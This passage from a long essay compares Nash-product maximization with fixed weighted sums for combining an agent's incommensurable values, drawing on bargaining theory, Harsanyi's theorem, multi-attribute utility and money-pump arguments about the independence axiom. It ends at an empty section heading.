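*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* describes a social planner's weights in this unit-free way, by the rate at which the planner would trade one person's chance of their most preferred alternative against another person's. To compare weights across menus, though, we have to keep the prizes the same. If each prize were the best option on the current menu, the first prize would be worth 10 on the first menu and 20 on the second. The rate would be 1% for 1% on both menus, hiding a real change in the weights.

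The product maximizer takes the same option whether the unit of the first value has changed or the options have improved on that value, but an additive agent needs to know which has happened. It should halve its weight on the first value if the unit has changed, but keep its weights and move to (17.89, 4.47) if the options have improved. This could also count against the product, because the product maximizer never shifts towards a value when all the options improve on it in the same proportion, however large the improvement.

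### Moving the disagreement point

A change in the disagreement point can change the weights even when the options and the units stay the same. In the quarter-circle example, if the first value would get 5 instead of 0 without a compromise, the disagreement point becomes (5, 0) and the agent maximizes (*x* − 5) × *y*. The ratio of the supporting weights is *y*/(*x* − 5), and it must equal the rate of exchange along the frontier, which is *x*/*y*. So *y*² = *x*(*x* − 5), and combining this with *x*² + *y*² = 100 gives 2*x*² − 5*x* − 100 = 0. The solution is about (8.43, 5.38), with weights of about 1.57 to 1.

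The first value ends up with more utility than before (8.43 instead of 7.07), although it gains less from the compromise (3.43 instead of 7.07). It gets the larger weight because its gain is smaller. An agent with fixed weights of 1 and 1 would stay at (7.07, 7.07).

If the disagreement point moves in a straight line towards the chosen outcome, all the gains shrink in the same proportion, so the outcome and the ratio of the weights stay the same. For instance, with a disagreement point of (3, 3), the agent still chooses (7.07, 7.07).

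Other changes reverse the agent's ranking of two outcomes. With gains measured from (0, 0), the outcome (7.07, 7.07) beats (8, 6) by 50 to 48. With gains measured from (5, 0), it loses by about 14.6 to 18. So if the result of failing to compromise differs between decisions, the agent's objective differs too, not just its weights.

### One ranking for every menu

As long as the disagreement point and the powers stay constant, the agent ranks outcomes the same way on every menu. It always prefers (7.07, 7.07) to (8, 6), and (8, 6) to (9, 5). If a curve joins all the points with the same product, its slope where it touches the frontier gives the supporting weights. At (14.14, 7.07), a small increase in *x* raises the product by 7.07 per unit, and a small increase in *y* raises it by 14.14 per unit, so the weights are 1 to 2. The slope varies from point to point, but changing the menu doesn't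 move the curves.

Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, show how closely this single ranking is tied to Nash's axioms. They consider rules that may select several outcomes at once, on menus that need not be convex. If such a rule is efficient and continuous and satisfies a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that allows for ties, its choices on all menus follow from one complete and transitive ranking. Independence of scale then determines the form of the ranking. Multiplying a gain by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the comparison between two outcomes can depend only on the differences between their logarithms. It follows that *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when

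*α*₁(log *x*₁ − log *y*₁) + … + *α*ₙ(log *x*ₙ − log *y*ₙ) ≥ 0.

The powers are therefore constant weights on the logarithms of the gains. Only the rate at which units of one gain trade for units of another varies, and whether an agent can coherently let that rate vary is a separate question.

The ranking covers every pair of outcomes only if the agent has settled its powers. One of the more permissive rules that Nakada and Nakamura study uses a range of powers and ranks one outcome above another only if its product is larger under all of them. On the quarter circle, if the power for the first value ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, every frontier point with *x* between 6.32 and 7.75 would be acceptable under this rule.

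### The product as a minimum over weighted sums

We can also write the fixed ranking in terms of weighted sums. Take all the pairs of positive weights whose product is 1, such as (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0.1, 10). For a given outcome, multiply each gain by its weight and average the results. The smallest average that any of these pairs can produce is the square root of the product of the gains, known as their geometric mean. For *n* values with positive gains, the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product, and

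The geometric mean (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) equals the minimum of (*λ*₁*x*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*x*ₙ)/*n* over all positive weights with *λ*₁ × … × *λ*ₙ = 1.

The proof uses the fact that the average of several positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, and equals it only if the numbers are all the same. Because the weights multiply to 1, the weighted gains have the same geometric mean, *G*, as the gains themselves, so the average of the weighted gains is at least *G*. If we choose *λ*ᵢ = *G*/*x*ᵢ, every weighted gain equals *G*, and so does the average. These weights are admissible because their product, *G*ⁿ divided by the product of the gains, is 1.

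The table applies this to the two outcomes on the stretched frontier.

| Outcome | Average with weights (1, 1) | With (0.71, 1.41) | With (0.5, 2) | Smallest over all admissible weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (14.14, 7.07) | 10.61 | 10 | 10.61 | 10 |
| (17.89, 4.47) | 11.18 | 9.49 | 8.94 | 8.94 |

A product maximizer finds each outcome's smallest average of weighted gains over all admissible weights, then chooses the outcome for which this smallest average is largest. The set of admissible weights is the same on every menu, but the weights that give the smallest average depend on the outcome. With unequal powers, the admissible weights satisfy *λ*₁^*α*₁ × … × *λ*ₙ^*α*ₙ = 1, and each weighted gain counts towards the average in proportion to its power.

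This form also lets the agent find the supporting weights without first finding the outcome. For each admissible pair, it calculates the largest average on the menu, then chooses the pair that makes this largest average smallest. On the stretched frontier, the largest average is 11.18 with weights (1, 1) or (0.5, 2), but only 10 with (0.71, 1.41), which has the ratio 1 to 2. The method works because the average at the Nash point is at least *G* under every admissible pair, and under the supporting weights no point on the menu has an average above *G*. The agent still has to examine the whole menu, so it must repeat the calculation when the menu changes.

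### Matveenko's two-stage game

Matveenko builds a bargaining procedure on the same idea. In the first stage, the players settle on a set of admissible weights without knowing which bargains they will face. In the second, an arbitrator picks a vector of weights from the set and an outcome for a particular bargain. Matveenko thinks of the arbitrator as a community, and of the weights as the public's view of how well off each player is. The players try to influence this view through the media and gossip.

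The arbitrator multiplies each player's gain by that player's weight and makes the smallest result as large as possible. A high weight is bad for a player because it makes the player look well off already, so each player tries to lower their own weight and raise the others'. Matveenko assumes that when player 2's weight falls by 1%, player 1's rises by *b*₂/*b*₁ percent, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the players' bargaining powers, so a stronger player concedes less. Solving the resulting differential equation shows that *λ*₁^*b*₁ × *λ*₂^*b*₂ stays constant. If the players have equal powers, the product of the weights is constant.

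Suppose the constant is 1 and the bargain is the stretched frontier. With weights of (1, 1), the arbitrator's best choice gives both players 8.94. With (0.71, 1.41), it can choose (14.14, 7.07), where both weighted gains are 10, and no other admissible pair of weights allows more. For any outcome, the best weights make the weighted gains equal, and their common value is a constant times the Nash product with its powers rescaled to sum to 1. The arbitrator therefore chooses the Nash outcome. Matveenko proves that it would reach the same outcome by maximizing the minimum weighted sum, as in the dual form above.

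Matveenko points out that the arbitrator's choice of weights works against the player who is worst off, because when the weighted gains are equal, whoever gains least has the highest weight. This happens even though maximizing the smallest weighted gain might seem to protect that player.

The result depends heavily on how the players make concessions in the first stage. If they kept the sum of the weights constant instead of the product, the same arbitrator would maximize the harmonic mean of the gains (the number of players divided by the sum of 1/gain). That rule doesn't generally give the Nash outcome, and it depends on the units used to measure each player's gains. So the game doesn't give an independent reason to multiply the gains, but it shows how players with fixed powers could agree on a permanent set of possible weights and still use different weights from that set in each bargain.

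### Should the loss of unused options matter?

If the agent loses only options it wasn't going to choose, then under independence of irrelevant alternatives the outcome stays the same, and so do the weights given by the formula. For example, if *x* can no longer exceed 8 on the quarter circle, the agent still chooses (7.07, 7.07), with weights of 1 to 1. Nakada and Nakamura quote a critic of the axiom, William Thomson, who asked in 1994 about a loss of options skewed against one party: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

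Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, argues that the outcome should be allowed to reflect the resulting shift in bargaining power. Nakamura's weaker axiom applies only if all the players have the same maximum utility as each other, both before and after the loss of options. Combined with independence of scale, it covers any loss that leaves the maximums unchanged or lowers them all in the same proportion. The cap at 8 lowers only one player's maximum, so the axiom lets the outcome change.

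The rules that satisfy this axiom, along with standard conditions such as efficiency and symmetry between the players, still maximize products, but the powers can vary with the outcome. Nakamura describes them as the decisions of an arbitrator who consults experts. For each outcome, each expert divides every player's gain by the most that player could get on the menu. The expert calculates the Nash product under many powers, multiplies each product by a number that is lower for powers the expert finds more reasonable, and reports the smallest result. The arbitrator values each outcome at the highest report and chooses the outcome with the highest value.

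The ordinary Nash rule results when there is one expert, who considers only equal exponents. If a single expert instead finds all exponents equally reasonable, the product is smallest when the entire exponent goes to the player with the smallest fraction of their maximum, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Nakamura calls the exponents weights, but they apply to a product rather than a sum.

An intermediate case is one expert who accepts any powers from 0.45 to 0.55. On the full quarter circle, the outcome is still (7.07, 7.07). With the cap, that point would give the first value 88% of its maximum and the second 71%, so the expert puts a power of 0.45 on the first value. The best outcome is then (6.71, 7.42), which is worse for the first value, the one that lost options.

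Bargaining power is easier to attribute to negotiators than to the values of a single agent. It isn't clear why health should get less when the agent loses the chance of an extreme outcome for health that it was never going to choose. Nakamura accepts that the criticism fails if a welfare function is given from outside, and argues that independence of scale then becomes the questionable axiom. An agent built to maximize a Nash product has such a function, so a critic would have to object to the choice of that function.

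### Scaling each value by its range

Relative utilitarianism is another way to add utilities without a common unit. It rescales each person's utility so that the worst alternative scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then adds. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives it from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which showed that no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. Dhillon and Mertens argue that we can say one person's preference between two alternatives is stronger than another person's only by comparing those alternatives with others. Their main change is therefore to weaken Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that social preferences may respond to how intense people's preferences are.

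Rescaling gives each utility a weight of 1 divided by its range. If we take the range from the menu, the second menu in the original example has ranges of 20 and 10, so the weights are 1 to 2 and the outcome is (14.14, 7.07), the same as for the product. The two rules differ when *x* is limited to 8, where rescaling gives weights of 1/8 and 1/10, or 1.25 to 1.

| Rule | Outcome without the cap | Outcome with *x* at most 8 | Supporting weights with the cap |
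| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash product | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.07, 7.07) | 1 to 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.07, 7.07) | (6.25, 7.81) | 0.8 to 1 |
| One expert, powers from 0.45 to 0.55 | (7.07, 7.07) | (6.71, 7.42) | 0.9 to 1 |
| Sum of utilities rescaled by the menu | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.81, 6.25) | 1.25 to 1 |

Under relative utilitarianism, the value that lost its best options ends up with more, because each remaining unit is now a larger share of its range. The critics of Nash's axiom wanted that value to end up with less.

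Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the menu-based rule for bargaining, with the disagreement point as zero. On any one menu, the rule ranks lotteries as a VNM agent would, since it maximizes a weighted sum. But the ranking can change from one menu to another, which Peitler allows. Without the cap, the rescaled sum is 1.414 for (7.07, 7.07) and 1.406 for (7.81, 6.25). With the cap, the sums are 1.591 and 1.601, so the ranking reverses. The Nash product ranks any two outcomes the same way on every menu, but no VNM agent could have that ranking.

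A rule can have both properties if it takes the range from something other than the menu. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) distinguish rescaling by the menu from rescaling by all the alternatives that could ever be on a menu. They identify the second with the rule of Dhillon and Mertens, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) also describes as applying to a fixed set of alternatives. The rule's weights don't depend on the menu, so if gains of 10 are possible in other situations, capping *x* at 8 today leaves the weights at 1 to 1.

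The choice of range can change which option wins, as in an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce (2021). Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only two options and we rescale by the menu, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the first option wins by 4 to 1. If the setting also includes alternatives in which one of the other four children dies instead, one toy is a tiny part of each of those four children's ranges, and the cure wins with a total of almost 5 against 4.

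Their economic example compares a single price with separate prices for students and adults. Moving from separate prices of $20 and $35 to a single price of $30 cuts the students' consumer surplus (the amount they would have been willing to pay above the price) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. The total rises, but as a fraction of the most each group could get at any price, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06 while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the rescaled sum is therefore higher with separate prices. Both weights come from the range of possible prices, so they would be the same for any other pair of policies.

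Rescaling by the setting therefore gives an agent fixed weights only if it knows the full range of what is possible. If it discovers that the first value could reach 20 rather than 10, the range doubles and the weight on that value halves. The weights become 1 to 2, as they did when the product maximizer's opportunities doubled.

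## Must a coherent agent have fixed weights?

A product maximizer can be consistent even though its supporting weights change with its menu. Consistency in choices among lotteries usually means satisfying the VNM axioms, which require an agent to maximize the expectation of one fixed utility function but don't specify how that function combines the agent's values. The function can be a product, provided that the agent multiplies its values before it averages over chance.

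### Three product maximizers

Suppose an agent with two equally powerful values has exactly two options. One is a sure outcome worth (4, 4). The other is a fair coin toss worth (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. The disagreement point is (0, 0).

The three versions of the product rule give three kinds of agent. A *menu maximizer* multiplies expected gains separately on each menu. A *policy maximizer* multiplies the expected gains from a whole policy. An *expected-product maximizer* multiplies the gains within each outcome and then averages the products.

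| Agent | Score of the coin toss | Score of the sure (4, 4) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menu maximizer | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Coin toss |
| Policy maximizer | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Coin toss |
| Expected-product maximizer | half of 0 plus half of 0 = 0 | 16 | Sure outcome |
| Additive agent with weights 1 and 1 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Coin toss |

The menu maximizer and the policy maximizer agree here because there is only one decision. They can disagree when a decision follows a chance event. Suppose heads still leads to (10, 0), but after tails the agent can choose between (0, 10) and (4, 4). The menu maximizer decides after the toss, so if the coin lands tails, it compares products of 0 and 16 and takes (4, 4). The policy maximizer compares the two policies before the toss. Taking (4, 4) after tails gives expected gains of (7, 2), with a product of 14, while taking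 (0, 10) gives (5, 5), with a product of 25. So it plans to take (0, 10) after tails, and it follows that plan if the coin lands tails.

The expected product equals the product of the expected gains plus their covariance, which measures how much the two gains rise and fall together. In the original coin toss, one value gains exactly when the other doesn't, so the covariance is −25, which cancels the product of the expected gains, 25. If the coin instead paid (10, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, the expected gains would still be (5, 5), but the covariance would be +25 and the expected product 50.

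Unlike the others, the expected-product maximizer also chooses differently if we replace the product with its square root. A menu maximizer would choose as before, because a larger product has a larger square root. But an agent that maximizes the expected square root is more cautious than one that maximizes the expected product. Suppose each is offered a sure (6, 6) or a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0). The expected-product maximizer takes the coin toss, because its expected product is 50 and the sure outcome's is 36. The agent that maximizes the expected square root takes the sure outcome, which gives 6, while the coin toss gives 5. Both agents rank sure outcomes in the same order, so that order doesn't determine how an agent of this kind should treat risk.

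### Which of them are VNM agents?

The menu maximizer and the policy maximizer both break the independence axiom. They rank a sure (4, 4) above a sure (0, 10), but the order reverses if we mix each of these half and half with (10, 0), because the mixtures are (7, 2) and (5, 5), with products 14 and 25. They also rate the original coin toss (25) above each of its possible outcomes (0 and 0), which no VNM agent would do.

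The expected-product maximizer satisfies all the VNM axioms because it ranks lotteries by the expectation of the same utility function, *xy*, on every menu. But this function has no fixed weights. Near (4, 4), the agent would give up one unit of *y* for one of *x*, while near (2, 8) it would give up four. If coherence means satisfying the VNM axioms, a coherent agent can let the relative importance of its values depend on how much of each it already has.

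### When is an additive utility function warranted?

Decision analysts reached the same conclusion in the 1960s and 1970s while working on practical problems. They studied how one person chooses between outcomes with several attributes, such as cost, safety and noise. In their approach, multi-attribute utility theory, the analyst starts with the person's preferences among lotteries and asks what form of utility function fits them.

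Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) gives a test for the additive form, which checks whether an agent is indifferent between gambles that give each attribute the same chances. The two coin tosses above are such a pair. One gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) and the other gives (10, 10) or (0, 0), so each attribute has an even chance of 10 or 0 in both. An agent that cares only about each attribute's own chances must be indifferent between them.

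If the agent is indifferent in every case of this kind, its utility function *u* must satisfy

*u*(*x*, *y*) + *u*(0, 0) = *u*(*x*, 0) + *u*(0, *y*).

Setting *u*(0, 0) to zero turns the right-hand side into a formula for *u*(*x*, *y*) with one term that depends only on *x* and one that depends only on *y*. Fishburn proved that the result holds for any number of attributes.

The expected-product maximizer fails the test, scoring the two tosses 0 and 50. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the attributes are. If *x* counts left shoes and *y* counts right shoes, the agent should care a great deal whether they arrive together. An additive agent would be indifferent between the two tosses, although one of them never delivers a pair.

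Ralph Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) uses a weaker condition. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the agent ranks lotteries over that attribute in the same way whatever fixed levels the others have. The shoe collector can meet this condition. With four right shoes or with eight, it ranks lotteries over left shoes by the expected number of pairs, as long as there are always enough right shoes to match. The function *xy* meets it too, at any positive level of the other gain. When each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function has the form

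*u* = *k*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *k*₂*u*₂(*y*) + *k* *u*₁(*x*)*u*₂(*y*).

The form is additive when *k* is zero and a pure product when *k*₁ and *k*₂ are zero. In *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), Keeney gave conditions that guarantee either an additive or a multiplicative function. The multiplicative function can include separate terms as well as the product. Each condition concerns trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over a single attribute, so a decision maker can check whether it is reasonable. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airport.

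Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, derive a pure product from a limited form of utility independence and a condition about worst levels. With two attributes, the worst-level condition is that if the first attribute is at its worst level, the outcome is as bad as possible, however good the second attribute is. Let the worst outcome have a utility of 0 and some better reference outcome, (*x**, *y**), a utility of 1. Utility independence means that for any fixed *y*, utility is a constant plus a positive multiple of *u*(*x*, *y**). At the worst *x*, both *u*(*x*, *y*) and *u*(*x*, *y**) are 0, so the constant must be 0. Setting *x* to *x** then shows that the multiple is *u*(*x**, *y*). Therefore *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y**) × *u*(*x**, *y*).

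The condition about worst levels is demanding. In the empty lot example, a clinic that does nothing for learning would have to be no better than leaving the lot empty. An agent that finds the clinic better than an empty lot, but also wants balance, could use the mixed form *x* + *y* + *kxy*. In the original choice, the coin toss then scores 10 and the sure outcome scores 8 + 16*k*, so the agent takes the sure outcome whenever *k* is more than 1/8.

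Bossert and Peters then write the utility of a lottery as the product of its expected utilities for each attribute. This is correct when the attributes vary independently, but not in general. For the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the product of the expected utilities is 5 × 5 = 25, which is the menu maximizer's score, but the expectation of the product is 0.

### The premise that forces a sum

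Coherence alone doesn't force a weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes unanimity, which requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another whenever it is better by each of the agent's values. In the original choice, the coin toss raises each value's expected gain from 4 to 5, but an agent that maximizes the expected product violates unanimity by taking the sure (4, 4).

It can also overrule its values in the other direction. A sure (6, 6) gives each value 6, while a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) gives each an average of 5, yet the expected-product maximizer prefers the toss. In both cases the agent's choice depends on whether the values gain in the same outcome, which no value's own ranking takes into account.

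The menu and policy maximizers respect unanimity when all the expected gains are positive, because raising every expected gain raises the product. They avoid Harsanyi's conclusion by giving up independence rather than unanimity. However, a series of separate choices by a menu maximizer can still leave every value worse off than a single plan would.

Unanimity is also stronger than Fishburn's test. An agent that maximizes the expectation of √*x* + √*y* is indifferent between Fishburn's two coin tosses, because it adds a function of each gain. But it prefers the sure (4, 4), which scores 4, to the original toss, which scores about 3.16. The agent is more cautious about each gain than the corresponding value implies, which Harsanyi's premise doesn't allow.

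Unlike a person, a value makes no choices of its own, so we have to infer its attitude to risk from the choices of the whole agent. If we vary one of the square-root agent's gains while holding the other fixed, we find that the first value's VNM utility is √*x*, not *x*. On that scale the agent adds up its values with fixed weights, and the conflict with unanimity disappears. No change of scale removes the conflict for the expected-product maximizer, because the two tosses in Fishburn's test give each value the same chances whatever utility function we assign to it, and the agent still isn't indifferent between them.

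### Does unanimity bind the values of one agent?

One common objection to unanimity doesn't apply inside a single agent. People who assign different probabilities to the same event can all favor a gamble for incompatible reasons, as when two people bet against each other because each expects to win. Mongin and Pivato (2016) distinguish unanimity before the uncertainty is resolved from unanimity afterwards. A society can respect both when the probabilities are given, but not in general when individuals have to form their own. Mongin and Pivato describe this limit as essentially equivalent to the failure of Harsanyi's theorems to extend to the case where individuals form their own probabilities. An agent with one set of beliefs applies the same probabilities to all its values, so a gamble can't look good by each of them because of conflicting beliefs.

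There is also a direct argument for the premise. If the agent cares only about the two values, and the coin toss is better for each of them, it is hard to see what the agent gains by refusing. The natural answer is that it also cares about the combination. It may want a life with some health and some learning, and the coin toss is certain to leave one of them out. Overruling a group of people who all want a gamble looks like paternalism, but an agent that turns down the coin toss for the sake of balance hasn't disregarded anyone's wishes about their own life.

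Some philosophers reject unanimity about prospects even for people. Greaves cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's paper "Decide as You Would with Full Information!", whose title is the principle behind their argument. Someone who cares about equality knows that one person will get 10 and the other nothing, whichever way the coin lands. They would choose (4, 4) if they knew the result, whichever it was, so by this principle they should choose it before the toss. The expected-product maximizer reasons the same way, since the product is 0 however the coin lands.

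A defender of Harsanyi can reply that an agent that cares about balance has three values, not two. If we count balance as a value with utility *xy*, then *x* + *y* + *kxy* is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The values also no longer agree about the coin toss, because it is worse for balance. This saves the premise, but if we can always add a value to explain a refusal, unanimity no longer rules out any VNM agent. The premise has content only if we settle the list of values beforehand.

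The conflict also matters less when an agent makes many similar choices and cares about its totals at the end. Suppose the expected-product maximizer faces the original choice three times. Taking (4, 4) each time leads to (12, 12), with a product of 144. If it tosses each time, all three tosses favor the same value with probability 1/4, which gives a product of 0. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives a product of 200. The expected product is 150, so the agent would rather toss every time. It would still overrule its values in large decisions that it faces only once.

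### Fairness as a reason to drop independence

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected on grounds of fairness to Harsanyi's requirement that the whole be a VNM agent. Suppose a society can give an item to one of two people, and both outcomes would be equally good. By independence, tossing a coin is no better than giving the item to the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. According to Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Diamond started this line of criticism, Sen developed it in 1970, and Harsanyi responded in 1975.

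If the good is worth 10 to whoever gets it, an additive agent with equal weights scores both gifts and the toss at 10. The expected-product maximizer scores all three at 0. Only an agent that multiplies expected gains agrees with Diamond, since it scores the gifts at 0 and the toss at 25.

Garrabrant extends the argument to a single agent. His main example is a married couple choosing a city, but he thinks it also makes sense for individual people to be fair to their different kinds of preferences. The argument is weaker for a single agent than for a couple. A person who loses a fair coin toss may accept the result because they had a chance of winning. If an agent tosses a coin between health and learning and ends up with no learning, it is harder to explain why having had a chance of learning should be worth anything.

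Some of Garrabrant's readers replied that he had described a decision procedure, not a preference. One granted that a group might use an inefficient rule because of limits on information or computation, or to give its members the right incentives, but said the group should then call the rule a mechanism or an institution, because by Harsanyi's theorem only a weighted sum behaves as a group's preferences should. This reply assumes that preferences must obey the VNM axioms, which Garrabrant denies. Calling the rule a mechanism doesn't change how the agent acts, though it affects whether we should call the agent irrational.

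Another objection was that the couple could do better if the person who gets their way compensates the other. Garrabrant agreed that people who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the sum at that rate and then compensate whoever lost out. But he was concerned with decisions too large for efficient compensation. The same limit applies to an agent's values, since gains in health can make up for lost learning only if the agent has options that turn one into the other.

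### The 2026 debate about the axiom

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a general case for dropping independence. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove before they discovered consistent geometries without it. It also cites the Allais paradox as evidence. Most people prefer a sure million euros to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair comes from the first by replacing an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so an agent that satisfies independence can't have both preferences.

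In the comments, Elliott Thornley replied that people may have a good reason for these choices that doesn't violate the axiom. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is more disappointing than simply getting nothing, so the two are different outcomes. The post's author objected that redescribing outcomes this way can make any pattern of choices consistent with the axiom, which would then rule nothing out. Diamond's example can be redescribed in the same way. If "losing after a fair toss" and "losing without one" count as different outcomes, a VNM agent could value fair tosses.

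But the Allais paradox gives little support to the product. The menu and policy maximizers have to rate a gamble above its best possible prize, and someone who makes the usual Allais choices need not. Several of the alternatives to expected utility that the post lists rule this out. Under rank-dependent utility, for example, an agent can give extra weight to the best or worst results but never prefers a lottery to its best outcome. Betweenness theories require any mixture of two equally good lotteries to be as good as they are, whereas the product maximizer finds (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good and the toss between them better. Quadratic utility is the closest match on the list, because with two values and equal powers the product of expected gains is a quadratic function of the probabilities.

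### Can others exploit an agent that breaks the axiom?

The standard argument for independence is that agents who violate it will give up gains and get nothing in return. Suppose a menu maximizer holds a contract that yields gains of (10, 0) on heads and (4, 4) on tails. It would give up 1% of both gains to change the tails outcome to (0, 10), since that raises the product of its expected gains from 14 to about 24.5. If the coin then lands tails, it would give up another 1% to change back. It ends up with about (3.92, 3.92), when it could have kept (4, 4) by doing nothing. If the coin lands heads, the maximizer has still lost the first 1%.

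An agent that foresees the second trade can refuse the first, which is called sophisticated choice. *On The Independence Axiom* originally presented this as a defense against exploitation, but the author added a correction after Thornley pointed out that such an agent may still pay for something it could have had for free. In this example, a menu maximizer with foresight keeps the original contract, with its product of 14, because it foresees that it would refuse (0, 10) after tails. It would also pay to avoid learning the result of the toss before the original choice between the toss and (4, 4). If it knew the result, it would take (4, 4) either way, and before the toss it rates that prospect at 16, compared with 25 for the toss.

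The post bases its defense on Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem that independence follows from dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out its plans. Consequentialism, in the technical sense used here, means that its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. The menu maximizer violates dynamic consistency. The policy maximizer keeps to its plans but violates consequentialism, because it takes (0, 10) after tails based on what would have happened after heads. It won't pay to change back, so the pair of trades can't exploit it. Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990 under the name "resolute choice".

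The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects the defense in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). As Thornley summarizes the problem, a resolute agent must either act against its preferences when the time comes or change them to fit the plan, and changing them does nothing to defend the preferences it started with. A defender of the policy maximizer can reply that it never preferred (4, 4) after tails, so it has no preference to suppress. It ranks policies, and its ranking is the same before and after the toss. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* traces the disagreement to decision-tree separability, which an updateless agent rejects. This is Gustafsson's term for the assumption that the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach.

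Garrabrant had made the same connection in a 2022 comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes. He wrote that every argument he knew for maximizing expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possibilities its observations have ruled out. But an agent can be updateless without breaking the axiom. One commenter on the 2026 post noted that such an agent can still maximize an ordinary expected utility when it chooses its policy. The policy maximizer doesn't, since it would rather toss a coin between a policy devoted to health and one devoted to learning than adopt either. So being updateless protects the policy maximizer from exploitation but doesn't give it a reason to multiply expected gains.

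An agent whose values lack a common unit has to multiply expected gains, or do something similar, only if it also insists on unanimity. Otherwise it could maximize the expected product of the gains, which doesn't require a common unit either. Independence and unanimity together lead to a weighted sum, and the agent would then need some basis for choosing the weights.

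## Would a product maximizer that plans ahead fix its weights?

A policy maximizer, which chooses the whole plan with the largest product of expected gains, acts as if it had fixed its weights. Its choices maximize the same weighted sum in every situation it has planned for, although it may need a separate rule for ties. A menu maximizer maximizes the product separately at each decision, so its weights can change every time, which sometimes leads to a worse result by all of its values.

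### Why one set of weights covers the whole plan

Suppose an agent will face one of several situations, each with a known probability and its own menu. A policy picks one point from each menu. Each value's expected gain is the average of its gains across the situations, weighted by their probabilities.

The expected gains that policies can produce form a convex set. Each menu is convex, so the agent can get halfway between two policies by choosing the point halfway between their choices in every situation. The theorem about supporting weights therefore applies to whole policies. If the best policy has expected gains *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ, it also maximizes the weighted sum with weights *α*₁/*X*₁, …, *α*ₙ/*X*ₙ.

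We can work out this sum one situation at a time. Write *π*(*s*) for the probability of situation *s*, and *x*ᵢ(*s*) for the gain of value *i* there. Then

*w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ = the total, over all situations, of *π*(*s*) × [*w*₁*x*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ(*s*)].

Each bracket depends only on what the agent does in that situation. If another point on one of the menus had a larger bracket, the agent could raise the total by switching to it there and leaving the rest of the policy alone. The best policy already has the largest total, so in every situation with a positive probability, its choice maximizes the weighted sum, with the same weights each time.

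The product of the expected gains doesn't split up like this. When we multiply *X*₁ by *X*₂, some terms combine the first value's gain in one situation with the second value's gain in another, so the best choice on one menu depends on all the others. Once the agent has weights that account for this dependence, it can deal with each menu separately, except where options tie.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a closely related result about agents in distant parts of the universe who can't affect one another but care about what happens everywhere. Each agent picks a point from its own feasible set, and the points add up. If all the agents maximize the same weighted sum with positive weights, the total is Pareto optimal. If two agents use different weights and the frontiers are smooth, the total isn't Pareto optimal, because those two could adjust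 their choices in opposite directions and leave everyone better off. Where a frontier has a corner, the weights don't have to match exactly.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. A unit spent on Alice's aims is always worth 1 to her, while spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns in each place. If we measure gains relative to both spending everything on their own aims, the Nash outcome has each of them spend about 1.85 units on Bob's aims, although Alice is twice as rich. At that level, a little more spending would give Bob about 0.52 per unit, so the weights in both places are 0.52 for Alice and 1 for Bob. A single agent's possible situations correspond to Treutlein's separate agents.

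The argument assumes that what the agent would do in one situation has no effect on the others. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a standard exception, counterfactual mugging. Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The best policy is to pay, which is worth $45 on average. This policy still has supporting weights, but the agent can't apply them one menu at a time, because once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss under any positive weights.

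### Five worlds

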